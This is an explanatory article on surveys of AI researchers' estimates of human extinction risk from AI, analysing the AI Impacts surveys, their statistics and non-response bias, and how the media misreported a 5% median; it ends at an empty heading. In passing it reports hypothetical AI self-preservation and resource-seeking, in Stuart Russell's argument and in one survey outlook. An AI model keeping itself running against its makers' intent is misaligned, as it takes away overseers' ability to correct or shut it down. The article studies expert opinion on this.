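# Do AI experts agree that AI could cause human extinction? What the surveys show and how they are reported

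## What it would mean for experts to agree or disagree

Arguments about whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity go back to online forums of the 1990s, as the Los Angeles Times recounts in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Since 2016, survey researchers have asked people who work on AI how likely this is, and some prominent scientists and executives have volunteered their own estimates. The estimates vary widely. A list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, runs from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety.

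One reading of this spread is that experts form two separate camps, one with estimates near 1% and the other with estimates near 20%. Press accounts often describe the debate this way. The Los Angeles Times, for example, contrasted researchers who fear a loss of control with "optimists" who expect people to catch problems in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also describe two sides in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They put Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, on the worried side, and LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng on the other.

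On the shared-concern reading, most experts think the risk is large enough to take seriously but disagree about its size. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, September 2026) describes five experts who all fear extinction but "do not agree on the odds". The newspaper picked them because they warn of the risk, so their agreement is weak evidence of wider agreement. A treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further, asserting a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is a significant threat.

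This matters a great deal to anyone who cannot judge the technical arguments and has to decide whom to believe. If experts form two camps, an outsider has to pick one, and the average of all the estimates may match nobody's opinion. If they share a concern but differ over its size, an outsider can at least rely on the shared part. The commentator Richard Hanania was more pessimistic than either case would suggest, writing that an outsider can usually trust a consensus, but that here "the field can't agree on anything". Yudkowsky and Soares see the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature. They write that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe, while AI researchers build ever stronger systems and still dispute the basics. They grant that disagreement does not prove the danger is real, and advise readers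 to weigh the arguments for themselves.

### What the numbers are numbers of

Extinction risk, in the strict sense, is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that extinction means the death of everyone on the planet.

Few surveys ask about extinction alone. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Severe disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control over the future. Katja Grace, who leads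 the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the team wanted to capture every outcome that amounts to the end of humanity. The two outcomes share one answer, so nobody can separate them afterwards. A respondent who gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 4% answers 5%, as does one who gives extinction 4% and disempowerment 1%. Grace concedes that "risk of extinction" can therefore be a misleading summary, and that some respondents wrote in about other outcomes. Writers easily drop the second half of the question. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives an ESPAI average of 14.4% within 100 years as "extinction risk", without mentioning disempowerment.

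An AI catastrophe is a large disaster short of extinction, and whoever asks about it decides how large. One researcher may set the threshold at a million deaths and another at a tenth of humanity. Some people give estimates without setting a threshold. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include extinction or fall well short of it.

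P(doom) is the informal name for one person's probability that AI ends in extinction or something comparably bad. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. People often quote a p(doom) without a definition or a time period, which makes Hinton, for example, look as if he keeps changing his mind. Yudkowsky and Soares report his own assessment as above 50%, with no time limit. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives his estimate as 10–20% within three decades. In September 2026, according to the International Business Times, he called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". One person could hold all three views at once, since a longer period leaves more time for disaster, although the highest figure seems to be a judgement made before Hinton allowed for colleagues' opinions.

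Estimates are also hard to compare because only some assume that somebody builds an AI better than humans at everything. A person who thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it, and a 20% chance of extinction if they do, can truthfully answer 20% with that assumption or 10% without it.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Experts are worried about extinction" can express at least four claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the next.

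Experts who agree that AI could cause human extinction may mean that extinction is more likely than not. Soares believes this and calls extinction the most likely outcome. Others may mean only that extinction has at least a stated chance, such as 5% or 10%. This claim is much weaker than it sounds in a headline, because someone who says 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely as extinction. Astral Codex Ten (2023), the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, listed estimates ranging from 2% to above 90% from people it counted as concerned. Most of the people listed by name did not think doom was more likely than not.

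A different claim is that reducing the risk should be a priority. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement includes no probability, so a signatory might privately put the risk at 1% or 90%. Someone who puts it at 0.5% can think the stakes justify the effort, and someone who puts it at 10% can oppose the effort because nothing proposed so far seems likely to work.

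Finally, the sentence can mean that extinction is the person's greatest worry, which depends on what else worries them. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about war or disinformation. Grace reports anecdotally that AI researchers commonly express more concern about other issues. The University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?* describes an "AI Safety" camp concerned with large-scale catastrophe and an "AI Ethics" camp concerned with present harms such as injustice. These camps disagree about which problems come first, which is little evidence of whether they would give different probabilities of extinction.

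So concern about extinction can be a minority view if it means "more likely than not" or "my greatest worry", and a majority view among the same people if it means "at least a 5% chance" or "this should be a priority". Much of the public disagreement over what experts think consists of people using evidence for one of these meanings to argue about another. For example, the treaty proposal describes a consensus about a threat "that should be addressed", which is a claim about priorities, but the survey figure it cites is about probability. In that survey, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 62% gave less. A better figure from the same survey is that 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, though the question defined safety research broadly enough to include much besides extinction.

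Yes-or-no questions are even worse. The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. A "no" could mean a zero chance, a 2% chance, or "not with today's systems", so the three-to-two split supports none of the four claims.

### Ten answers and their headlines

Suppose ten experts state the probability that AI will cause human extinction, with no time limit, and answer as follows, in per cent:

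0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 70

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is the ordinary average, which is the total of 162 divided by ten, or 16.2%. The two highest answers account for 120 of the 162. If both of those experts had said 25% instead, the mean would fall to 9.2% and the median would still be 5%.

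The quartiles are the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list. Here they are 1%, the middle answer of the lower five, and 20%, the middle answer of the upper five. Half of all answers lie between them. (Software that interpolates between answers may put the upper quartile slightly lower.) The list is invented, but its median, mean and distance between quartiles equal those of the 2023 ESPAI question quoted above.

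Both averages are valid. The median is the view of an expert in the middle of the field. The mean suits a reader who has no idea which of the ten experts is right and gives each an equal chance. It is misleading to report either one as "what experts believe" and leave out the rest of the results, even though every headline below is accurate.

| Headline | Basis in the ten answers |
|---|---|
| Most experts see at least a 5% chance of extinction | Six answers: 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 70 |
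| Most experts put the risk below 10% | Six answers: 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5 |
| Average expert estimate: about one in six | The mean, 16.2% |
| Nine in ten experts do not think extinction likelier than not | Only one answer is above 50% |
| Experts who see no risk outnumber those who expect extinction | Two answers of 0, one above 50% |

The top two rows sound like opposite findings, but both describe a majority of the same ten people, and the two experts who said 5% belong to both majorities. With the same answers, raising the threshold from 5% to 10% would turn the worried majority of six into a minority of four.

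### How to tell two camps from one spread

A journalist could also report from the ten answers that some experts say 1% while others say 20%. Those figures are the quartiles, which mark the edges of the middle half of a single list. If five of another ten experts said 1% and the other five said 20%, the quartiles would be the same, but the experts would be in two camps, and the median and mean, both 10.5%, would match no one's view. The quartiles alone therefore don't show whether experts are split into two camps.

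If experts form two camps, their estimates should cluster in two groups with few in between. An empty space between 5% and 10% may only reflect people's habit of choosing round numbers. How far apart two estimates look also depends on the scale. On an ordinary scale 0.01% and 1% are close together, but on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number by ten, they are as far apart as 1% and 100%. In a 2022 chart of expert estimates of extinction by 2100, Hanania saw answers from 0.1% to 100%, spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale, which is wide disagreement without a gap. Hanania's article also cites a December 2024 survey with quartiles of 1% and 25% for extinction or extreme disempowerment. The median was 10%, which suggests that some experts gave estimates in the middle, although the quartiles alone might suggest two camps.

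Experts could also divide into camps by their other beliefs. Two experts with estimates of 3% and 12% might belong to different camps if those estimates come from incompatible views of what AI is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked for such camps by asking 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to rate their agreement with nine statements, and found two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch off a misbehaving one, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control unprompted.

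This is the best evidence for two camps, but it is weaker than the labels suggest. Field drew a link between two beliefs wherever their correlation reached 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and their answers differed sharply from everyone else's. Including a small, distinctive group like this can create correlations in the whole sample. The respondents' views also overlapped. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. A person can think the alarm is exaggerated and still think the problem deserves attention, which is roughly what the shared-concern reading predicts.

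The label "optimist" has the same problem. Grace and colleagues found that, of the 2023 ESPAI respondents who thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, 48% also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

### Who counts as an expert, and who answers

At least four groups could count as the experts. Published AI researchers know the technology, but as Grace and colleagues point out, they have no known skill at forecasting. Many have also never studied this question. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Staff at the leading laboratories see unreleased systems, but their employers have money at stake. The Los Angeles Times reports the suspicion that companies talk up the danger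 to attract regulation that keeps smaller rivals out. Safety specialists know the arguments best, but many chose the job because the arguments had already persuaded them. Superforecasters, who have a strong measured record of predicting near-term world events, are practised with probabilities, but no one has a track record of predicting extinction.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can change the result. Before an event at Harvard, the audience answered almost the same question as the ESPAI researchers, and its mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The wording differed slightly, the audience chose from ranges of probability, and the surveys were more than two years apart. Still, people who choose to attend an event about extinction from AI are hardly representative of any wider group.

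Surveys of experts can also suffer from non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from those who do not. The response rate, or the share of people invited who answered, was 15% for ESPAI in 2023 and an estimated 10% for Field. A low response rate leaves room for this bias but does not prove that it exists. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, illustrated how large it could be in a January 2024 comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. In his example, researchers who put the risk at 10% or more are three times as likely to answer as their colleagues, which makes a true share of 20% look like roughly 40%. For instance, if 20 of 100 researchers are worried, and 30% of the worried and 10% of the rest reply, the survey collects six worried answers and eight others, so the worried make up 43% of the replies.

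Some experts object to estimating the probability of extinction at all. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such numbers present speculation as measurement. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in an ESPAI survey and later regretted it, complaining in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. People who hold this view and decline to answer are missing from a list of probabilities, and it would be a mistake to count them as zero, because declining to give a number does not imply a low estimate.

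## The AI Impacts surveys of published researchers

The 5% figure often cited as AI researchers' view comes from ESPAI. AI Impacts has kept the survey's questions almost unchanged since 2016, so the series is also a rare record of how opinion in the field has changed. The latest published answers are from October 2023. They show what researchers thought before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so quoting them as the field's current view would be misleading.

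### Whom AI Impacts invited

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to take its surveys. In 2022 it contacted a random half of the researchers who had published there in 2021, because another survey was using the other half of the addresses. Between June and August 2022, 738 people responded, 17% of those contacted.

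In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Anyone who had published at one of the six venues in the previous year qualified, however many papers they had written. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but messages to 1,607 bounced. In October 2023, 2,778 people answered at least one question, which is 15% of the working addresses. Adding venues seems to have changed the results little, since Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

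The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and paid people to take part. To test whether payment raised the response rate, it offered $50 to one random group of about a thousand and nothing to another. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes.

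These measures were meant to limit non-response bias. Researchers who don't know that a survey covers extinction can't decide whether to answer on that basis, and $50 gives those with little interest a reason to reply. The topic was not fully hidden, because the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts showed each person a random selection of the questions. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and the lowest rate for any question was 90%. Readers have sometimes seen a few hundred answers to an extinction question and mistakenly concluded that most respondents skipped it.

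### The wording of the questions

Extinction came up twice. The first time was in the impact question, which everyone answered. It was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

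Later, each respondent got one of three direct questions, chosen at random. All three begin "What probability do you put on", and all three name the same outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the time limit:

- The general version asks about "future AI advances causing" this outcome and sets no time limit.
- The loss-of-control version asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it, again with no time limit.
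- The 100-year version repeats the general wording and adds "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts introduced it in 2023.

None of the direct questions assumes that HLMI will exist, so people who doubt that anyone will ever build it could give lower answers for that reason. In 2016, respondents answered only the impact question.

### The answers

| Question | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
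|---|---|---|---|
| Impact question, "extremely bad" | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% | 38% |
| General version | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control version | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year version | not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% | 41% |

In 2016 the median for an extremely bad impact was also 5%. On the same question in 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, and Grace and colleagues report that one in ten gave at least 25%. Concern about extinction is therefore a majority view if concern means giving a 5% chance or more to something this bad. With a threshold of 10%, between three-eighths and half of the field are concerned, depending on the question. With a threshold of 25%, a small minority are, at least on the impact question.

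In one passage, the paper describes the respondents counted in the last column of the table as giving more than 10%, and elsewhere as giving at least 10%. Only the second description can be right. The median on the loss-of-control version is exactly 10%, so no more than half of respondents can have answered above 10%, but the reported share is 51%. Many people answer "10%", and changing "at least" to "more than" wrongly describes all of them as having given a higher number.

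Seniority makes little difference. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that 56% of researchers whose work had at least 10,000 citations gave at least 5% on the impact question, as did 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field. The longest-serving researchers were therefore about evenly split, and did not as a group dismiss the risk. Academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5% on the direct questions. The median was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America.

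Answers to the direct questions changed little from 2022 to 2023. On the impact question, the median stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The 2022 figures are less reliable because each direct question had about 150 answers and only 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. It is reassuring that the 2023 survey, with a sample several times larger and almost no drop-outs, gave nearly the same results.

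The clearest change across the surveys is that the median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely bad outcome did not change.

### Hope and worry in the same people

The average respondent in 2023 gave a 23% probability to an extremely good impact, 29% to a good one, 21% to a neutral one, 18% to a bad one and 9% to an extremely bad one. On average, respondents gave good outcomes about twice as much probability as bad ones, and 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad.

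It is hard to sort the respondents into a camp that expects an extremely good outcome and a camp that expects an extremely bad one, because nearly two-thirds (64%) gave some probability to both. Almost half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

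Respondents agreed more widely that AI safety research should have higher priority. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise it compared with the present. In 2023, 34% said "much more", 36% "more", 22% "about the same", and 8% "less" or "much less". The share wanting more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, so most of the growth came before ChatGPT. Respondents were given examples of safety research, which included work on long-term existential risks, work on making models easier to interpret, and policy research on spreading AI's benefits. Half of the respondents also saw an example about reducing bias in AI models, but adding it made no difference to the results.

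A narrower question relates more closely to extinction. Respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable AI system will pursue the objective it has rather than the one its makers meant, and will try to keep itself running and acquire resources to succeed. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 14% said it was not real or not important. But only 31% said working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, while 39% said it was about as valuable and 30% said it was less valuable.

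Other answers suggest less alarm. Of the 671 people asked, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. When AI Impacts asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. A researcher can put 5% on disaster, think that most worried people misunderstand the technology, and want faster progress. This weakens the case for citing the 5% as support for a pause. It also weakens the reading that researchers share a concern, because those who share it agree little about what to do.

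### One spread, with no gap in the middle

If researchers were split into one group near 1% and another near 20%, few answers should fall between 5% and 10%. Grace and colleagues did not publish a count of every answer, but subtracting the shares they did publish shows roughly how answers to the 2023 impact question were distributed.

| Probability of an extremely bad impact | Share of respondents |
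|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% |
| From 5% to just under 10% | 20% |
| From 10% to just under 25% | about 28% |
| 25% or more | about 10% |

One in five respondents is in the range that should be nearly empty. The direct questions allow a similar but looser check. Across the three versions combined, about 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. Grace notes in AI Impacts' FAQ that when the combined answers are ranked from lowest to highest, the one 45% of the way up is 5%, so at least 55% gave 5% or more. At least about 8% therefore gave an answer of at least 5% but less than 10%, and the true share could be much higher.

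The same remark shows that answers cluster at exactly 5%. If the answer at both the 45% mark and the median is 5%, then at least one answer in twenty is exactly 5%. Such clustering explains how the median can be exactly 5% in three surveys over seven years while other measures change. Opinion can shift a fair amount before the middle respondent's answer is no longer 5%, so the steady median is weaker evidence of steady opinion than it seems.

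The quartiles on the general version were 19 percentage points apart in both years. The median was 5%, so the lower quartile must be between 0% and 5%, and the upper quartile between 19% and 24%. Since people prefer round numbers, the quartiles were most likely 1% and 20%. In the two-camp reading, these same numbers are the two camps' estimates, but about half of all respondents gave answers between them.

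By the same reasoning, the quartiles were probably 1% and 30% on the loss-of-control version, where they are 29 points apart, and 0.1% and 20% on the 100-year version, where they are 19.9 points apart. If so, about a quarter of researchers put the risk within a century at 0.1% or less.

Grace and colleagues do not give the share who answered zero, although it can be counted from the public anonymised data. Since 64% gave a non-zero probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad impact, at most 36% can have put zero on an extremely bad one. The real share is smaller if anyone ruled out only the extremely good one. On the general version of the question, a lower quartile of 1% would mean that no more than about a quarter answered zero.

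The figures count against two camps at 1% and 20%, but they cannot show whether the people below 5% include a separate group of near-certain sceptics. The table's top row combines someone who says 4% with someone who says one in a million, and the ratio between those answers is far larger than the ratio between 4% and 90%.

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Because 85% of invited researchers did not respond, critics have reason to ask whether those who were worried about AI were more likely to reply. Grace answers that a response rate of 15% is ordinary. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a similar University College London survey got 4%. This is a fair defence of the team's effort, but a survey with a typical response rate can still have a skewed sample.

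The better replies concern when people learned that the survey asked about extinction. About 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages of questions, and extinction comes up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If the subject had put off large numbers of people, we would expect many to have left when they reached it.

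Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning they had discussed it a few times at most, the median on the direct questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal. Only about a tenth of respondents chose the highest answer, "a great deal". Committed safety researchers probably did respond more readily, as Grace concedes, but removing them does not change the median.

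The team also used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women, highly cited researchers, and people in industry or in Asia were less likely to take part. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates, so lower participation there would pull the figure down. AI Impacts found no statistically significant link between most of these characteristics and opinion, though women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

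Two other checks are too small to provide strong evidence. In 2022 Grace varied the logos on the invitation, sometimes including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, and saw similar response rates. In 2024 she gave people who declined to take part a link where they could say why. Twelve replied, and two of them objected to what such surveys might lead to.

Together these replies rule out the idea that activists produced the 5% figure. A milder bias is harder to rule out, and even a small one could affect the result. Suppose that researchers who put at least 5% on an extremely bad impact responded at a rate of about 17%, and everyone else at about 13%. Concerned researchers would then make up 58% of the sample but only half of the field. No survey of this kind can detect a difference that small. The claim that a large share of researchers give at least 5% is therefore much better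 supported than the claim that most do. Even if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond, as in Christiano's example, they would still be about 31% of the field.

### Objections to the questions and the money

Scientific American collected complaints about the 2023 round. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that some questions require people to assume that HLMI will arrive, which not every researcher accepts. His objection applies to the impact question but not to the three direct questions, which don't make that assumption. The direct questions produced higher means (14% to 19%, against 9%), so the assumption does not explain the high numbers.

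Van Erven's complaint that the survey named no mechanism for extinction is fair for the general version of the question. The loss-of-control version names one in outline, and it drew the highest answers of all. A detailed account of how people would lose control, and how that would kill them, might have drawn lower answers, but AI Impacts has not tried this. Van Erven's objection therefore still partly holds, because respondents estimated the probability of an outcome without saying how they thought it would come about.

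Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funds work on AI risk, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey. Critics quoted in Scientific American connect its subject with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. They say that speculation about the future draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination. Grace replies that money for this kind of survey is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the funding, about $100,000, was paid to respondents to reduce bias.

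Readers don't have to take her word for this, because the team registered its 2023 analysis in advance and released the anonymised answers, and a journal reviewed the paper. The critics have a point about the choice of subject, where a funder's interests are more likely to show than in the answers. A foundation worried about discrimination might have paid for a survey with no question about extinction. But the 2023 survey also covered everyday harms, and respondents rated them as more concerning than the exotic ones. For example, 86% said that AI-assisted false information deserves substantial or extreme concern.

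### How far the wording moves the answers

Small changes in wording had large effects on forecasts of when AI would reach certain milestones. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every *occupation* at 2116, even though the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given a year and asked for a probability put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts, including the averages.

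The extinction answers are steadier, with medians of 5% or 10% whatever the wording, but they are not consistent. The median was 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI systems, and 5% for the same outcome caused by AI advances in general. The first cannot be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two versions to different people, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but two large random groups should not differ in this direction if both were reporting a settled estimate. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

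The result of the impact question is similarly puzzling. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% rather than 16%, even though that outcome should cover everything the direct questions cover and respondents had to assume HLMI would exist. The mean was probably lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

A 2019 survey outside the ESPAI series gave a still lower figure. Baobao Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2016 ESPAI, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, using the same scale of impacts. Their median for "extremely bad" was 2%. In 2022, researchers in computational linguistics were asked whether decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of 327 respondents, 36% agreed, although such a catastrophe could fall well short of extinction.

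Within ESPAI, the median varied only between 5% and 10% depending on the wording, so a headline that gives 5% and one that gives 10% may differ only in the question asked. Zhang's team used the same scale, so the 2% it found needs another explanation. The team surveyed different people at an earlier date.

### When people say 5%, do they mean 5%?

People rarely deal with probabilities below 1%, and they may lean towards whole numbers when they have to enter a percentage in a box. Someone who thinks extinction is a remote possibility might type "5" to mean "very unlikely" without ever considering one in a million.

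An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, gives some support to this worry. They asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different formats. In one format, people first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than under the usual format. A drop of this size would turn the ESPAI median of 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

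Grace gives several replies in the AI Impacts FAQ. A researcher who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Nearly half of respondents gave 10% or more on the direct questions, so even if "5%" is a slip for something tiny, the answers of 10%, 20% or 50% still need explaining. She adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen the effect only once, in people with less mathematical training than AI researchers, and that even if the effect is real, the lower answers need not be the better ones.

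The point about whole numbers is persuasive for the median but much less so for the lowest answers. Grace herself suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers would be better expressed as small fractions of a percent. That would not change the median and would hardly change the mean, but it would spread out the sceptical end of the distribution, where the published figures already give the least detail.

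Her other argument is weaker. She reasons that people who have thought a lot about AI risk have presumably come across other unlikely disasters, so going by the experiment, they should give lower estimates than the rest, but their estimates are slightly higher. However, people may think a lot about AI risk because it worries them, as her own paper points out about a similar comparison.

Neither format is neutral. A percentage box makes 5% feel small, and a list of freak accidents makes 1 in 300,000 feel normal. The experiment changed the examples and the answer format at the same time, so it can't show which change affected the answers. Giving both formats to a random sample of AI researchers would cost little compared with the rest of ESPAI and would settle more than further argument would. For now, the 5% is best read as "unlikely, but well within what I would plan for", not as a measurement.

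### The 2024 round and the stray quartiles

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. In July 2025 a forum user asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. Her FAQ, written after the journal version of the 2023 paper appeared in October 2025, still describes them as "coming soon".

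The December 2024 survey that Hanania cites, with a median of 10% and quartiles of 1% and 25%, matches none of the published rounds. The figures may have been released before publication, or the date may be a mix-up, because AI Impacts posted a different report that month. That report, Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), reanalyzes existing survey data, but it is about timing. It covers how to fit a curve to each person's forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone, and how to combine the curves. AI Impacts' announcement, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2024), confirms that the data are from 2023.

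The 2023 answers could not have produced quartiles of 1% and 25%. Those are 24 points apart, while the quartiles for the three direct questions were 19, 29 and 19.9 points apart. Pooling the three questions does not produce a match either, because fewer than half of the pooled respondents gave 10% or more, which puts the median below 10%. The impact question does not match because an upper quartile of 25% requires one in four respondents to give 25% or more, and only about one in ten did.

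The unpublished 2024 survey is therefore the likelier source, though only its publication can confirm this or show which question the figures are for. If they are for the loss-of-control version, the median has not changed, since that version already had a median of 10% in 2022 and 2023. The more familiar median of 5% came from a different version, so the 10% figure may not represent a doubling.

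The newest publicly available ESPAI answers are more than three years old. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents gave AI even odds of being able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics within 27 years. AI has since advanced in mathematics much faster than they expected. The same people might now give higher probabilities of extinction, but the last big surprise did not have that effect. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, ChatGPT appeared, two widely signed open letters warned of the dangers of AI, and the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer. Over the same period, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean went down.

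## How the 5% figure was reported

AI Impacts released the results of its 2023 survey in early January 2024, and news outlets quickly reduced them to one number. New Scientist's headline was "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists", which the news site OODAloop repeated. Later that month, Scientific American observed that the headlines were all variations on this claim.

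An accurate summary, only slightly longer, would have said that on every version of the question, at least half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to human extinction or something similarly bad, such as permanent disempowerment. Most of the errors in print came from confusing the share of respondents (half) with the probability they gave (5%), or from leaving out a qualification such as "or more", which makes the 5% a minimum.

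### A probability mistaken for a share of people

The news site Decrypt wrote that only about 5% of researchers saw a high chance of extinction. The 5% was the median probability the researchers gave, but Decrypt presented it as a share of the researchers. Although 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, Decrypt's readers could reasonably have concluded that 95% of researchers were not much worried.

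Scott Alexander, who is worried about AI, made a similar mistake about the 2016 survey. His Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes it as a survey of 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". The survey was sent to 1,634 people, about a fifth of whom responded, and 5% was again the median probability. Alexander had no motive to play down the danger, and in the same paragraph he correctly described an older survey's results as probabilities. The mistake is easy to make because both numbers are percentages, and "5% of researchers" is a much more familiar statistic than a median probability.

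Mathias Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, reports that 50 of the 559 people (9%) who answered the impact question in the 2022 survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance. In 2023, one in ten gave it at least a 25% chance. So even if "a high chance" means 25%, Decrypt's 5% was about half the true figure. More seriously, its sentence omits the many researchers who think extinction is unlikely but far from negligible.

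### One estimate for a whole field

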